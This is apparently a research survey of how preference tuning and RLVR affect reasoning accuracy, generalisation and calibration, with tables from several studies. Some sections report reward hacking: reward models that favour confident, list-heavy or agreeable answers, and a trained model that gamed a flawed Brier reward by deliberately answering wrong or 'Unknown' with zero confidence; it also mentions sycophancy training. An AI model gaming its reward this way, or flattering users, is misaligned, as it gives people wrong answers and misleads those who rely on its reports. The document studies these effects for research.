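As of December 2026, no known study directly compares SFT checkpoints with checkpoints tuned on ordinary preference data on tests of rule induction or analogy. Such a comparison would give the best evidence on whether preference tuning damages abstract reasoning.

The closest results don't settle whether preference tuning weakens a model's ability to infer a new rule from examples. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that text-davinci-003, a late version of GPT-3 tuned with RLHF, was particularly good at analogies. But earlier versions also did well on some tasks, and OpenAI changed more than the preference stage between versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

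*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model through each training stage, but it tests recall of information from the prompt, which doesn't require finding a rule. OLMo 2 7B failed 194 of 400 tests as a base model, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR, so DPO did no visible harm to recall. In a separate model trained by reinforcement learning on code alone, accuracy on a harder version of the test fell from 59 to 51 per cent over 2,400 steps.

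The open families with a checkpoint after every stage make the missing test fairly cheap. A laboratory could run it as follows:

- Invent rules after the training data was collected, such as altered arithmetic or a scrambled alphabet, and include some that conflict with ordinary knowledge and some that don't.
- Give each rule with 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples, to see whether tuning changes how many the model needs.
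- Add a version that states the rule outright. If only the examples version gets worse after tuning, the model has become worse at finding rules and not at applying them.
- Include test cases on which the intended rule and an obvious shortcut give different answers, and ask for the rule in words.
- Report accuracy and loss separately, because a rise in loss alone may be overconfidence.

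## Measuring accuracy on reasoning benchmarks and shifted problems

Since 2022, researchers have compared models before and after preference tuning on standard tests of reading, mathematics and science. These tests measure the ability to find new rules less well than the puzzles do, but they have produced far more results, and some come close to isolating the effect of the preference stage. Many show an alignment tax, though its size depends heavily on the test and the preference data.

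### The first alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues published scores for GPT-3, a model trained with SFT, and models trained with two versions of RLHF. The table gives the results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included examples of the task.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
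| SQuAD v2 (finding answers in a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Translation from French | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (judging whether a conclusion follows) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

DROP is the closest of these to a reasoning test. One of its questions gives the share of a city's population in each age group and asks which group is the second largest. The SFT model did as well as GPT-3, and the RLHF model scored 8 points lower. On HellaSwag, the score had already fallen after SFT, while on RTE, tuning raised the score.

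The SFT model in the table differs from the models that RLHF started from. It was trained for 16 passes through the example answers, while the starting models were trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The gap between the columns therefore only approximates the effect of the preference stage.

The prompt also affects the scores. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the SFT model 15.8 and the RLHF model 13.1, so most of the loss appeared after SFT. DROP scores an answer by how many words it shares with the reference answer, so a correct answer scores lower when it is written as a full sentence. Examples show the model that a short answer is enough, so part of the loss without examples may come from answer style.

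To mix in the pretraining text, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the RLHF objective:

γ · E[log π(z)]

- z is a passage of pretraining text.
- π(z) is the probability that the model under tuning gives to that passage.
- γ sets how much this term counts, and they used 27.8.

Tuning used eight pretraining passages for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. When the prompt included examples, the resulting model recovered most of the loss on DROP and all of it on SQuAD. Without examples, it scored only 15.2 on DROP.

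Strengthening the KL penalty didn't work as well as adding pretraining text. In tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and scores on DROP and SQuAD still didn't fully recover. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the tuning prompts, so it doesn't directly limit changes in how the model translates French, for example, whereas the pretraining text covers a much wider range of material. Even with the added text, the small model's scores on both tests fell slightly below GPT-3's when they doubled the length of training.

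### No average loss on GPT-4's exams

The best-known evidence against a general loss of accuracy from post-training comes from OpenAI, which tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after post-training. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the tuned model 74.0. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability on these exams came mainly from pretraining.

The average conceals large movements in both directions. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15.

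| Exam | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AMC 12 (competition mathematics) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |

Many of these changes could be due to chance. The AMC 12 has 25 questions, so the 12-point gain is three more correct answers. With so few questions per exam, the results can rule out a large loss across all subjects but not a moderate loss in one.

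The exams are also a forgiving test because they follow familiar formats and the prompts contained worked solutions to similar questions. OpenAI didn't compare the models on written answers because its method for collecting them would have favoured the model that was better at following instructions.

### A tax that grows with the reward

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked the loss of ability as training progressed. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model, with SFT on chat conversations and then tuned it on Anthropic's published comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. In each round, the model generated several answers to each prompt, and they trained it on the one that a reward model scored highest. They measured the loss of ability against the SFT model, so their results cover only the preference stage.

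As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. A developer who stopped early would have seen a gain on common-sense questions and losses on the other two.

Lin and colleagues tried several ways to limit the damage, including stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, and training only a small set of added weights. All of them reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best trade-off came from a very simple method, which is to average the weights from before and after RLHF:

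θ_mixed = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

If one weight was 0.2 before RLHF and 0.6 after, it becomes 0.4 when α is 0.5. The developer can do this after training and try many values of α with little compute.

Averaging also beat replaying pretraining text on two of the three groups of tests, even when there was four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. The replayed text was still only about 0.01 per cent of the pretraining set. Unlike replay, averaging needs no pretraining data, which many developers of open models don't release.

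Lin and colleagues explain why averaging models can help by analysing a simplified classifier in which each model relies on a set of clues that sometimes fail. Two models trained for similar tasks may use different clues, and their average can use both sets, which are less likely to fail together. The researchers expected averaging to help most in a network's early layers, which handle general features of language that many tasks share. When they averaged only the first third of the layers, both the reward and the test scores improved.

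Lin and colleagues then gave each third of the network its own α. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model tuned with DPO, this raised reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9 and the win rate on a chat test from 8.1 to 9.3 per cent. The gains are small, and they acknowledge that some of the alignment tax remains. They recommend an average α of 0.2, which by their formula takes only a fifth of each weight, on average, from the tuned model. That probably won't always be enough to keep the full benefit of tuning, so developers should test several values.

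### Rewarding the right answer for the wrong reason

In newer models, preference fine-tuning can lower accuracy on much harder problems. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) took Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, and gave it a further round of RLHF on prompts from real chats. Their reward model was a language model that wrote out its reasons before choosing the better of two answers.

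A judge can choose the correct reply for a bad reason. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge prefers a comforting reply to a cold, clinical one because the comforting reply uses a bulleted list. If the judge rewards lists, a model can raise its score by writing more of them.

Developers usually train a judge by checking only its verdict. Lai and colleagues found that this raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on one set of comparisons from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent. It also raised the share of correct verdicts with faulty reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. Their alternative, R-Align, rewards the judge only if its verdict is correct and its reasons match those in a reference judgment. This lowered the share to 29.2 per cent.

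The next table shows how Qwen3-8B performed after training with rewards from each judge. GPQA tests graduate-level science, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and WildBench tests replies to real users.

| Judge used for RLHF | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.6 | 67.6 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 72.8 |
| 8B, verdict only | 73.7 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 47.4 | 84.3 |
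| 8B, R-Align | 75.4 | 64.2 | 59.0 | 51.5 | 89.2 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5 | 64.8 | 57.1 | 50.1 | 88.1 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.5 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 49.4 | 92.6 |

All four judges lowered all three mathematics and science scores, but the R-Align judges lowered them less than the ordinary judges did. On AIME 2025, the smaller ordinary judge lowered the score by 9.3 points and the smaller R-Align judge by 3.4. For the larger judges, the losses were 2.8 and 0.4 points. The results on code were less consistent, since the larger R-Align judge did slightly worse than its ordinary counterpart. The smaller R-Align judge also lowered the score on IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, from 32.0 to 26.9, a bigger loss than the ordinary judge caused.

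The differences on AIME amount to at most three problems out of 30, so the pattern across tests is better evidence than any single score. That pattern suggests that part of the loss in accuracy comes from what the judge rewards, and that a better judge can reduce it. With the smaller ordinary judge, the mean of eight tests rose from 53.9 to 57.6 because gains in chat outweighed losses in mathematics, science and code, so the average alone would have hidden those losses.

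### The choice and order of preference data

*Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model in four stages, using preferences from language models. The first stage used easy pairs, with one answer from a model told to answer well and one from a model told to answer badly. The last stage used pairs of ordinary answers, which were often hard to tell apart. The comparison method used only ordinary pairs.

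| Model | Test | Before tuning | Ordinary pairs | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | MMLU | 42.3% | 40.8% | 42.8% |
| | GSM8K | 21.5% | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 68.2% | 66.8% | 68.3% |
| | GSM8K | 58.9% | 59.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | MMLU | 77.0% | 75.4% | 78.8% |
| | GSM8K | 80.2% | 79.8% | 81.1% |

Ordinary training reduced MMLU scores by 1.4 to 1.6 points in all three models, while the new method caused no loss. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a consistent change of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. The changes on GSM8K are too small to interpret.

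The researchers credit the order of the data, saying that easy pairs give training a stable start. But the two methods also used different pairs, so the order may not be why MMLU scores held up. When the researchers trained on the same pairs in reverse or shuffled order, the resulting models won fewer comparisons against the starting model. For Gemma on helpfulness, the win rate was 93 per cent in the planned order, 85 when shuffled and 81 in reverse. This is good evidence that order affects the quality of chat answers, but they reported no MMLU or GSM8K scores for those runs.

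The amount of data may also matter. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons lowered its GSM8K score from 84.9 to 76.3 per cent and its average over five tests by 5.4 points. Tuning on a random subset lowered the GSM8K score only to 83.2 per cent and the average by 2.1 points, and kept 84 per cent of the gain in helpfulness. HumanEval was an exception, as the model tuned on the subset solved six fewer of the 164 programming problems than the model tuned on all the data. The comparisons date from 2022 and contain answers from weaker models than Llama 3.1, which may partly explain why using more of them did more harm.

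### Losses on some tasks and none on others

Preference tuning doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *MAPES* (2026), several existing alignment methods left GSM8K and GPQA scores about the same as the starting model's or slightly higher. According to the paper, two tests aren't enough to establish that reasoning was preserved in general, and part of an unusually large GSM8K gain came from the tuned model giving its answers in the expected format. Changes in format can therefore hide a loss of reasoning ability as well as create the appearance of one.

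A single training run can also affect tasks very differently. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports eight runs of DPO with an added SFT component meant to preserve existing skills. The average score fell by 0.6 points on extracting information, 3.5 on writing JSON and 30.2 on routing, where the model must reply with one label from a fixed list. Before the experiment, the researchers had set the largest acceptable change at 5 points, and routing exceeded that limit in all eight runs.

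They attribute the result to preference data that favoured long answers, since routing requires the shortest. A lack of matching preference pairs can't alone account for it, because extraction also had none and hardly changed, while JSON had 171 and still got worse. A 30-point loss on one-word answers may mean that the model had become wordy but could still choose the right label, though a program that expects only a label will fail either way.

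Given these mixed results, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, sensibly recommends measuring safety, user preference and task performance together instead of assuming that tuning must reduce some ability.

### Inputs unlike the tuning data

In experiments on summarising and following instructions, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reported that RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training examples, especially when the difference was large. We would expect the opposite if preference tuning simply narrowed a model to its tuning data. The same study also found that RLHF made summaries less varied, and *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites this as evidence that alignment narrows a model's outputs.

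This is important counter-evidence because it shows that a model can produce less varied answers and still handle new inputs better. But it doesn't contradict the losses on mathematics. Kirk and colleagues compared the quality of written answers, and in the R-Align experiments that kind of quality improved while accuracy on AIME fell. They also compared RLHF with SFT, so RLHF could score higher even if both had made the model worse at something the base model did well.

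Later work on reasoning models partly agrees. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of how SFT and reinforcement learning affect accuracy on problems outside the training distribution. Chu and colleagues (2025) found that SFT reduced this accuracy but reinforcement learning did not. Jin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning after SFT could restore some of the lost accuracy, but not all of it if SFT had badly overfitted the model.

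Nguyen and colleagues (2025), however, found that when reinforcement learning narrows a model's reasoning paths too far, accuracy on questions outside the training distribution also falls. This research mostly concerns training for reasoning, so it bears only indirectly on Kirk and colleagues' findings on preference fine-tuning.

### Accuracy over many tries

The accuracy scores above describe a model's typical answer. Pass@k, which Munjal and colleagues used with k set to 20, counts any success among k tries. If each try has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

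1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try has a 96 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent tries. A tuned model that never samples a correct solution has no chance of solving it, however many tries it has.

The ranking of two models can reverse as k, the number of tries per problem, grows. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem half the time and a hard one 5 per cent of the time. Tuning makes it solve the easy problem every time and the hard one never. Its average score for a single try rises from 27.5 to 50 per cent, but over 64 tries the base model averages 98 per cent while the tuned model still averages 50.

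Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a larger sample. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the sample are all wrong. With two correct answers out of ten, for example, pass@5 is 78 per cent.

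A model that fails a problem on all 64 tries may still be able to solve it. With a 1 per cent chance of success per try, it would fail all 64 more than half the time.

### The dispute over RLVR

Yue and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test whether RLVR teaches models anything new. The trained models did better than their base models on a single try, but the base models overtook them at large k. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already find, but doesn't expand the range of problems it can solve.

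Hu and colleagues describe several studies that support this view. Some found that SFT widens the range of solution paths a model explores and that reinforcement learning then narrows it. Cui and colleagues (2025) found that the gains from RLVR come with a fall in entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability. Once little entropy remains, the model can improve only slightly further.

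Liu and colleagues (2025), however, reported that models trained with RLVR produced solutions absent from the base model's answers. Yuan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues tried to explain the conflict using artificial tasks in which they controlled what the model already knew. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to combine skills on new kinds of problems if SFT had already taught it each skill separately. When SFT had taught complete solutions instead, the model generalised poorly, as in the earlier studies. After successful training, the remaining mistakes were mostly in the separate skills, which suggests that the model had learned to combine them.

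Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k, as with the clinical calculations in Munjal and colleagues' tests. A model that answers yes-or-no questions at random has a pass@10 of 99.9 per cent. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would solve 63 per cent of the problems if it had 1,000 tries at each. A base model with scattered answers may therefore catch up partly through luck. Lucky guesses are much less of a problem on programming tasks with thorough tests.

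The word "absent" is also hard to apply, because a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, and a base model would write almost any solution if sampled enough times. If training raises a solution's chance from one in a billion to one in two, researchers could say either that the model already had the solution or that it learned it. The second description is closer to the truth for anyone who uses the model.

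The dispute was still open when Hu and colleagues published their survey in January 2026, but it had become more specific. Researchers were asking which skills a model needs before RLVR can extend its abilities and how to combine RLVR with SFT.

### Why RLVR results don't carry over to preference tuning

RLVR and preference tuning can both concentrate a model's probability on fewer solutions. RLVR rewards correct answers, so when it narrows a model on mathematics, it usually keeps solutions that work. A preference judge may reward tone, length or layout instead, so the solutions that preference tuning keeps may be wrong. In the R-Align experiments, preference tuning lowered single-try accuracy on AIME, whereas RLVR usually raises it.

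The prompts differ too. RLVR trains on problems like those in the test, while preference tuning often uses general chat, so any change in mathematical performance is a side effect. DPO can also train on answers written by other models, which may contain solutions the tuned model would almost never have found itself. This isn't possible when a model learns only from its own attempts.

Yue and colleagues compared RLVR models with base models, but preference tuning normally follows SFT, which may already have widened or narrowed the model's range of solutions. To measure how preference tuning changes that range, a researcher would draw at least 64 answers per problem from the checkpoints before and after preference tuning and compare their pass@k scores at every k from 1 upwards.

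## Checking whether the reward pays for confidence

Reward hacking is the easiest of the three explanations to test, because a researcher can examine the reward itself. If reward hacking explains the overconfidence of tuned models, we would expect to see the following:

- Of two equally good answers, the more confident or agreeable one gets the higher score.
- The damage grows as the developer optimises harder against the reward.
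- Changing the reward, with everything else held the same, removes the damage.

Reward models can have other biases, such as a preference for typical text learned from annotators, but a bias towards confidence threatens calibration most directly.

### The same answer at two levels of confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this bias with RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They made two copies of the same answer and added a line to each stating a confidence out of 10, using a random number from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. Since the copies were otherwise identical, any consistent difference in reward score must have come from the stated confidence.

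| Model giving the scores | High confidence won, better answers | High confidence won, worse answers |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 97% | 87% |
| Reward model for Llama3-8B | 97% | 94% |
| Tülu 2 7B, tuned with DPO | 60% | 59% |

A good reward would favour high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. All three models favoured high confidence on both, although the bias was much weaker in the DPO model, whose own probabilities serve as its reward. The bias could also outweigh quality, since ArmoRM scored the worse answer higher in 8 per cent of the original pairs but in 59 per cent when the worse answer was given with high confidence and the better one with low confidence.

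This test takes little compute, and a developer can run it before any tuning starts. It doesn't show that human judges reward confidence, though. Preference data rarely contain explicit confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues point out, so the reward models were scoring a kind of text they had little training on.

### Changing the reward and nothing else

Leng and colleagues then tuned SFT versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF algorithm. The ordinary PPO run used prompts that didn't ask for confidence. In the other three runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence. One of these three runs kept the ordinary reward, and the other two changed it.

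The first altered form, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on copies of the same answer with high and low confidence. The reward model learns to score the confident copy higher if people preferred the answer and lower if they rejected it. The other form, PPO-C, keeps the ordinary reward model but removes the confidence statement before scoring, then adjusts the result:

r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − Δ) · (s − 0.5)

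- r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement.
- Δ is a running average of recent scores.
- s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

A stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward for an answer that scores one point above the average, and subtracts 0.8 if the answer scores one point below. Neither method requires knowing the right answers.

The table averages the results over six tests and two ways of prompting, one with a direct answer and one with step-by-step reasoning.

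| Training | Llama3-8B, ECE | Llama3-8B, accuracy | Mistral-7B, ECE | Mistral-7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.387 | 54.9% | 0.369 | 58.5% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.355 | 59.2% | 0.369 | 59.5% |
| PPO with confidence prompts, ordinary reward | 0.403 | 58.8% | 0.373 | 59.6% |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 60.2% | 0.299 | 59.6% |
| PPO-C | 0.271 | 59.7% | 0.324 | 59.7% |

On average, ordinary PPO lowered Llama's ECE and left Mistral's unchanged, although Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse than after SFT. These averages make sense if the bias concerns stated confidence, because the prompts in ordinary PPO didn't include a request for it. When the prompts did include one and the reward stayed the same, Llama's ECE rose to 0.403, while Mistral's hardly changed. On GSM8K's word problems, answered directly, this Llama model had an accuracy of 10.5 per cent and an ECE of 0.895,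 which add up to 1, as they would if the model claimed complete certainty every time.

The team also plotted confidence before and after preference tuning in two released pairs of models. The SFT models used a range of scores, while the tuned models gave mostly high ones. These plots can't show why confidence changed, because tuning also alters accuracy, answer length and style. The comparison between PPO-M and PPO with confidence prompts gives stronger evidence, because both started from the same model and used the same prompts and algorithm. Apart from chance, only the reward model can explain the difference in ECE, which was 0.088 for Llama and 0.073 for Mistral.

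So the reward can change calibration, but this doesn't prove that a biased reward caused the overconfidence, because a fix can work without removing the original cause. Both altered forms of PPO ended up better calibrated than the SFT models, so they did more than undo damage from tuning.

The two altered forms of PPO also did little to help the models distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is commonly measured by AUC, the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Average AUC was between 0.55 and 0.57 for ordinary PPO and both altered forms, so most of the improvement in ECE came from lower confidence overall. PPO-C's formula doesn't reward more precise confidence, because the adjustment is linear in s and the highest reward always comes from stating either 0 or 100 per cent.

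Leng and colleagues also added the confidence comparisons to DPO. On Mistral-7B, the average ECE fell from 0.362 to 0.224. But further DPO on the same answers without the confidence scores lowered it to 0.283, so more than half of the improvement came from the extra training.

### Too much optimisation

Human judgments are too expensive for a detailed study of what happens as optimisation continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers. They then tuned a language model to raise a small reward model's score and tracked how the large one scored the answers.

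At first both scores rose. Then the large model's score fell while the small model's kept rising. This is over-optimisation, and for reinforcement learning the large model's score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

- d is the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned model and the starting one.
- α and β are numbers fitted to the results. A larger β means that the score peaks sooner.

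With α at 1 and β at 0.5, for example, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and falls back to zero when d is 7.4. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early, since it limited how far the model moved but didn't improve the score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same rise and fall in methods like DPO.

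One likely cause is that the reward model becomes less accurate as the language model changes. It was trained on the SFT model's answers, and the tuned model soon writes answers unlike those. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed in a small artificial task that the reward model ranked the starting model's outputs well but got much worse as training moved the language model's outputs away from them.

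For language models, they tested a remedy: retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, with more weight on answers that the current model was likely to write. With a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent, as judged by a larger reward model.

It isn't clear how much of this came from a more accurate reward. The method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent version of the model, and in a separate single-run test that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent. Adding the retrained reward model raised it to 71.7 per cent. The weights on the pairs of answers were also nearly equal, so a pair that had become 1,000 times more likely counted less than 1 per cent more.

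These studies support the prediction that damage grows with optimisation, but they measured overall answer quality, not calibration. A reward model could still give better answers higher scores while also rewarding overconfidence, so a developer would need to measure ECE at several points during tuning.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

A model can learn overconfidence even when the judge is unbiased. Under RLVR's usual reward of 1 or 0, a model with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 on average by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know", so any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence. A wrong answer scores 0 whether the model claims to be 5 or 99 per cent sure, so the model has no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

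Kalai and colleagues make the same criticism of most benchmarks. They compare language models to students who guess on a hard exam, and argue that developers should change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for made-up facts. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average by answering. A model with a 60 per cent chance loses 0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain.

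Another solution is to ask for a confidence figure and reward its accuracy, using the Brier score with a minus sign so that higher is better. If the model states a confidence of q and its true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

−p · (1 − q)² − (1 − p) · q² = −(q − p)² − p · (1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the average reward is highest when q equals p. For a model that is right 60 per cent of the time, it is −0.24 at a stated confidence of 60 per cent, −0.33 at 90 per cent and −0.40 at 100 per cent.

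Used alone, this reward has a serious flaw. A model can give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and earn 0, which is better than −0.24 for an honest attempt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add 1 point for a right answer. With honest confidence, the average reward becomes

p − p · (1 − p) = p²

The expected reward rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being right. An answer with a 60 per cent chance, honestly reported, now earns 0.36 on average.

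Doubling the Brier penalty makes the average reward 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A model then gets a higher reward for deliberately answering a hard question wrong than for trying. Tan and colleagues checked whether models learn to do this by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a version of HotpotQA, a dataset of questions about several passages. They had removed some of the passages, which made many questions hard to answer.

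| Accuracy after training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

The model exploited the flawed rewards, and with the double penalty it lost the largest share of its accuracy on the hard questions, as expected from the arithmetic. Some models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The same double penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another, so a developer can't conclude from one good test result that a flawed reward is safe.

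### What RLVR does to calibration

Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on HotpotQA, once with ordinary RLVR and once with their combined reward. Neither run included SFT or preference tuning. They asked each model to state its confidence and also tested it on six datasets it hadn't trained on.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, ECE |
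|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLVR improved ECE on HotpotQA and worsened it on the other tests, but it probably affected confidence the same way on both. The RLVR model's accuracy and ECE add up to 1.00 on HotpotQA and on the other tests, again a sign that the model was almost completely certain of its answers. Accuracy rose enough on HotpotQA to narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy, but it barely rose on the other tests, so the extra confidence made calibration worse there. A developer who measures ECE only on the training task could easily miss the worse calibration on other tasks.

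The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and halved it on the other tests, but lowered accuracy on the training task by 0.9 points. A cruder method, which used a second language model to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right, worked almost as well. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests, but it requires training and running two large models.

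In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran RLVR on Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model. During training, the model's average confidence, based on its token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 49.0 to 60.4 per cent, and ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248.

To isolate overconfidence, they also calculated the error using only the groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under their formula, the error can never exceed ECE, so they probably divided by the number of answers in those groups rather than the total. If so, it could rise even if fewer answers were overconfident. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363. The rise in confidence is therefore clearer than the rise in overconfidence.

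### The cost of combining accuracy and calibration

Ma and colleagues also found that Damani and colleagues' combined reward could reduce accuracy. The next table gives averages over the five tests, using stated confidence.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| Correctness and Brier combined | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |

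The combined reward lowered average accuracy by only 0.9 points. Accuracy rose on the three easier tests but fell on the two AIME competitions, from 40.0 to 32.8 per cent on the 2024 edition, a difference of only about two problems. A drop from 32.0 to 26.7 per cent on a programming test makes chance a less likely explanation. That comparison may be less fair, though, because asking the ordinary RLVR model to state its confidence lowered its mathematics accuracy by 3 points.

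Their explanation is that training for accuracy and training for calibration conflict when a model is overconfident. Suppose the solutions a model is surest of are also more often right. Training for accuracy makes those solutions more likely, which raises average confidence. Training for calibration has to lower confidence, which makes the same solutions less likely. The conflict may be weaker than they suggest, because their proof holds accuracy fixed in the calibration step, and higher accuracy would also narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

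This doesn't contradict the proof by Damani and colleagues that the best possible model under the combined reward is both accurate and calibrated. Training may still take a poor route towards that model, or stop before reaching it.

Ma and colleagues propose separate rewards for correctness and calibration. The model writes its solution and then its confidence. The correctness reward trains only the solution tokens, and the calibration reward trains only the confidence tokens. The confidence target combines the result of the current attempt with the fraction of eight attempts at the same problem that were correct.

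The share matters because this method penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and target, without squaring it. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and the target is always 1 or 0, a confidence of 60 per cent gives an average error of 0.48, while a confidence of 100 per cent gives 0.40, so the penalty would encourage overconfidence. When the researchers removed the separation between the two rewards, accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent and ECE rose to 0.258.

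All of these experiments concern RLVR, which has no preference judge. They show that a reward that doesn't account for confidence can produce overconfidence, so overconfidence in a finished assistant doesn't prove that its preference data were biased. The remedies also require known answers, which most chat prompts lack.

### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

A flawed reward might also encourage agreeableness, which led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025. Sahoo (2026) deliberately built such a reward in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. During training, Qwen3-8B was given a wrong answer to a trivia question and asked whether it agreed. Agreeing scored 1 point, contradicting the user scored −1, and any other response scored 0.2. Words such as "definitely" added up to 0.5.

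Calibration didn't collapse, despite the paper's title. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 before training and 0.103 after, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). A control model trained on correct answers with supervised fine-tuning had an ECE of 0.099.

If the errors in the two measurements are independent, the published error bars are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.03 to a rise of about 0.04. A rise as large as GPT-4's, about 0.07, is therefore unlikely for this model and this amount of training.

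The experiment can't rule out a smaller effect, or a larger one after more training. The run lasted only 750 steps. The reward favored agreeing with wrong answers, but before training the model corrected them in two of three sample prompts. Sahoo cites a rising training loss as evidence that the model had changed, but the loss doesn't measure how often the model agreed with users after training.

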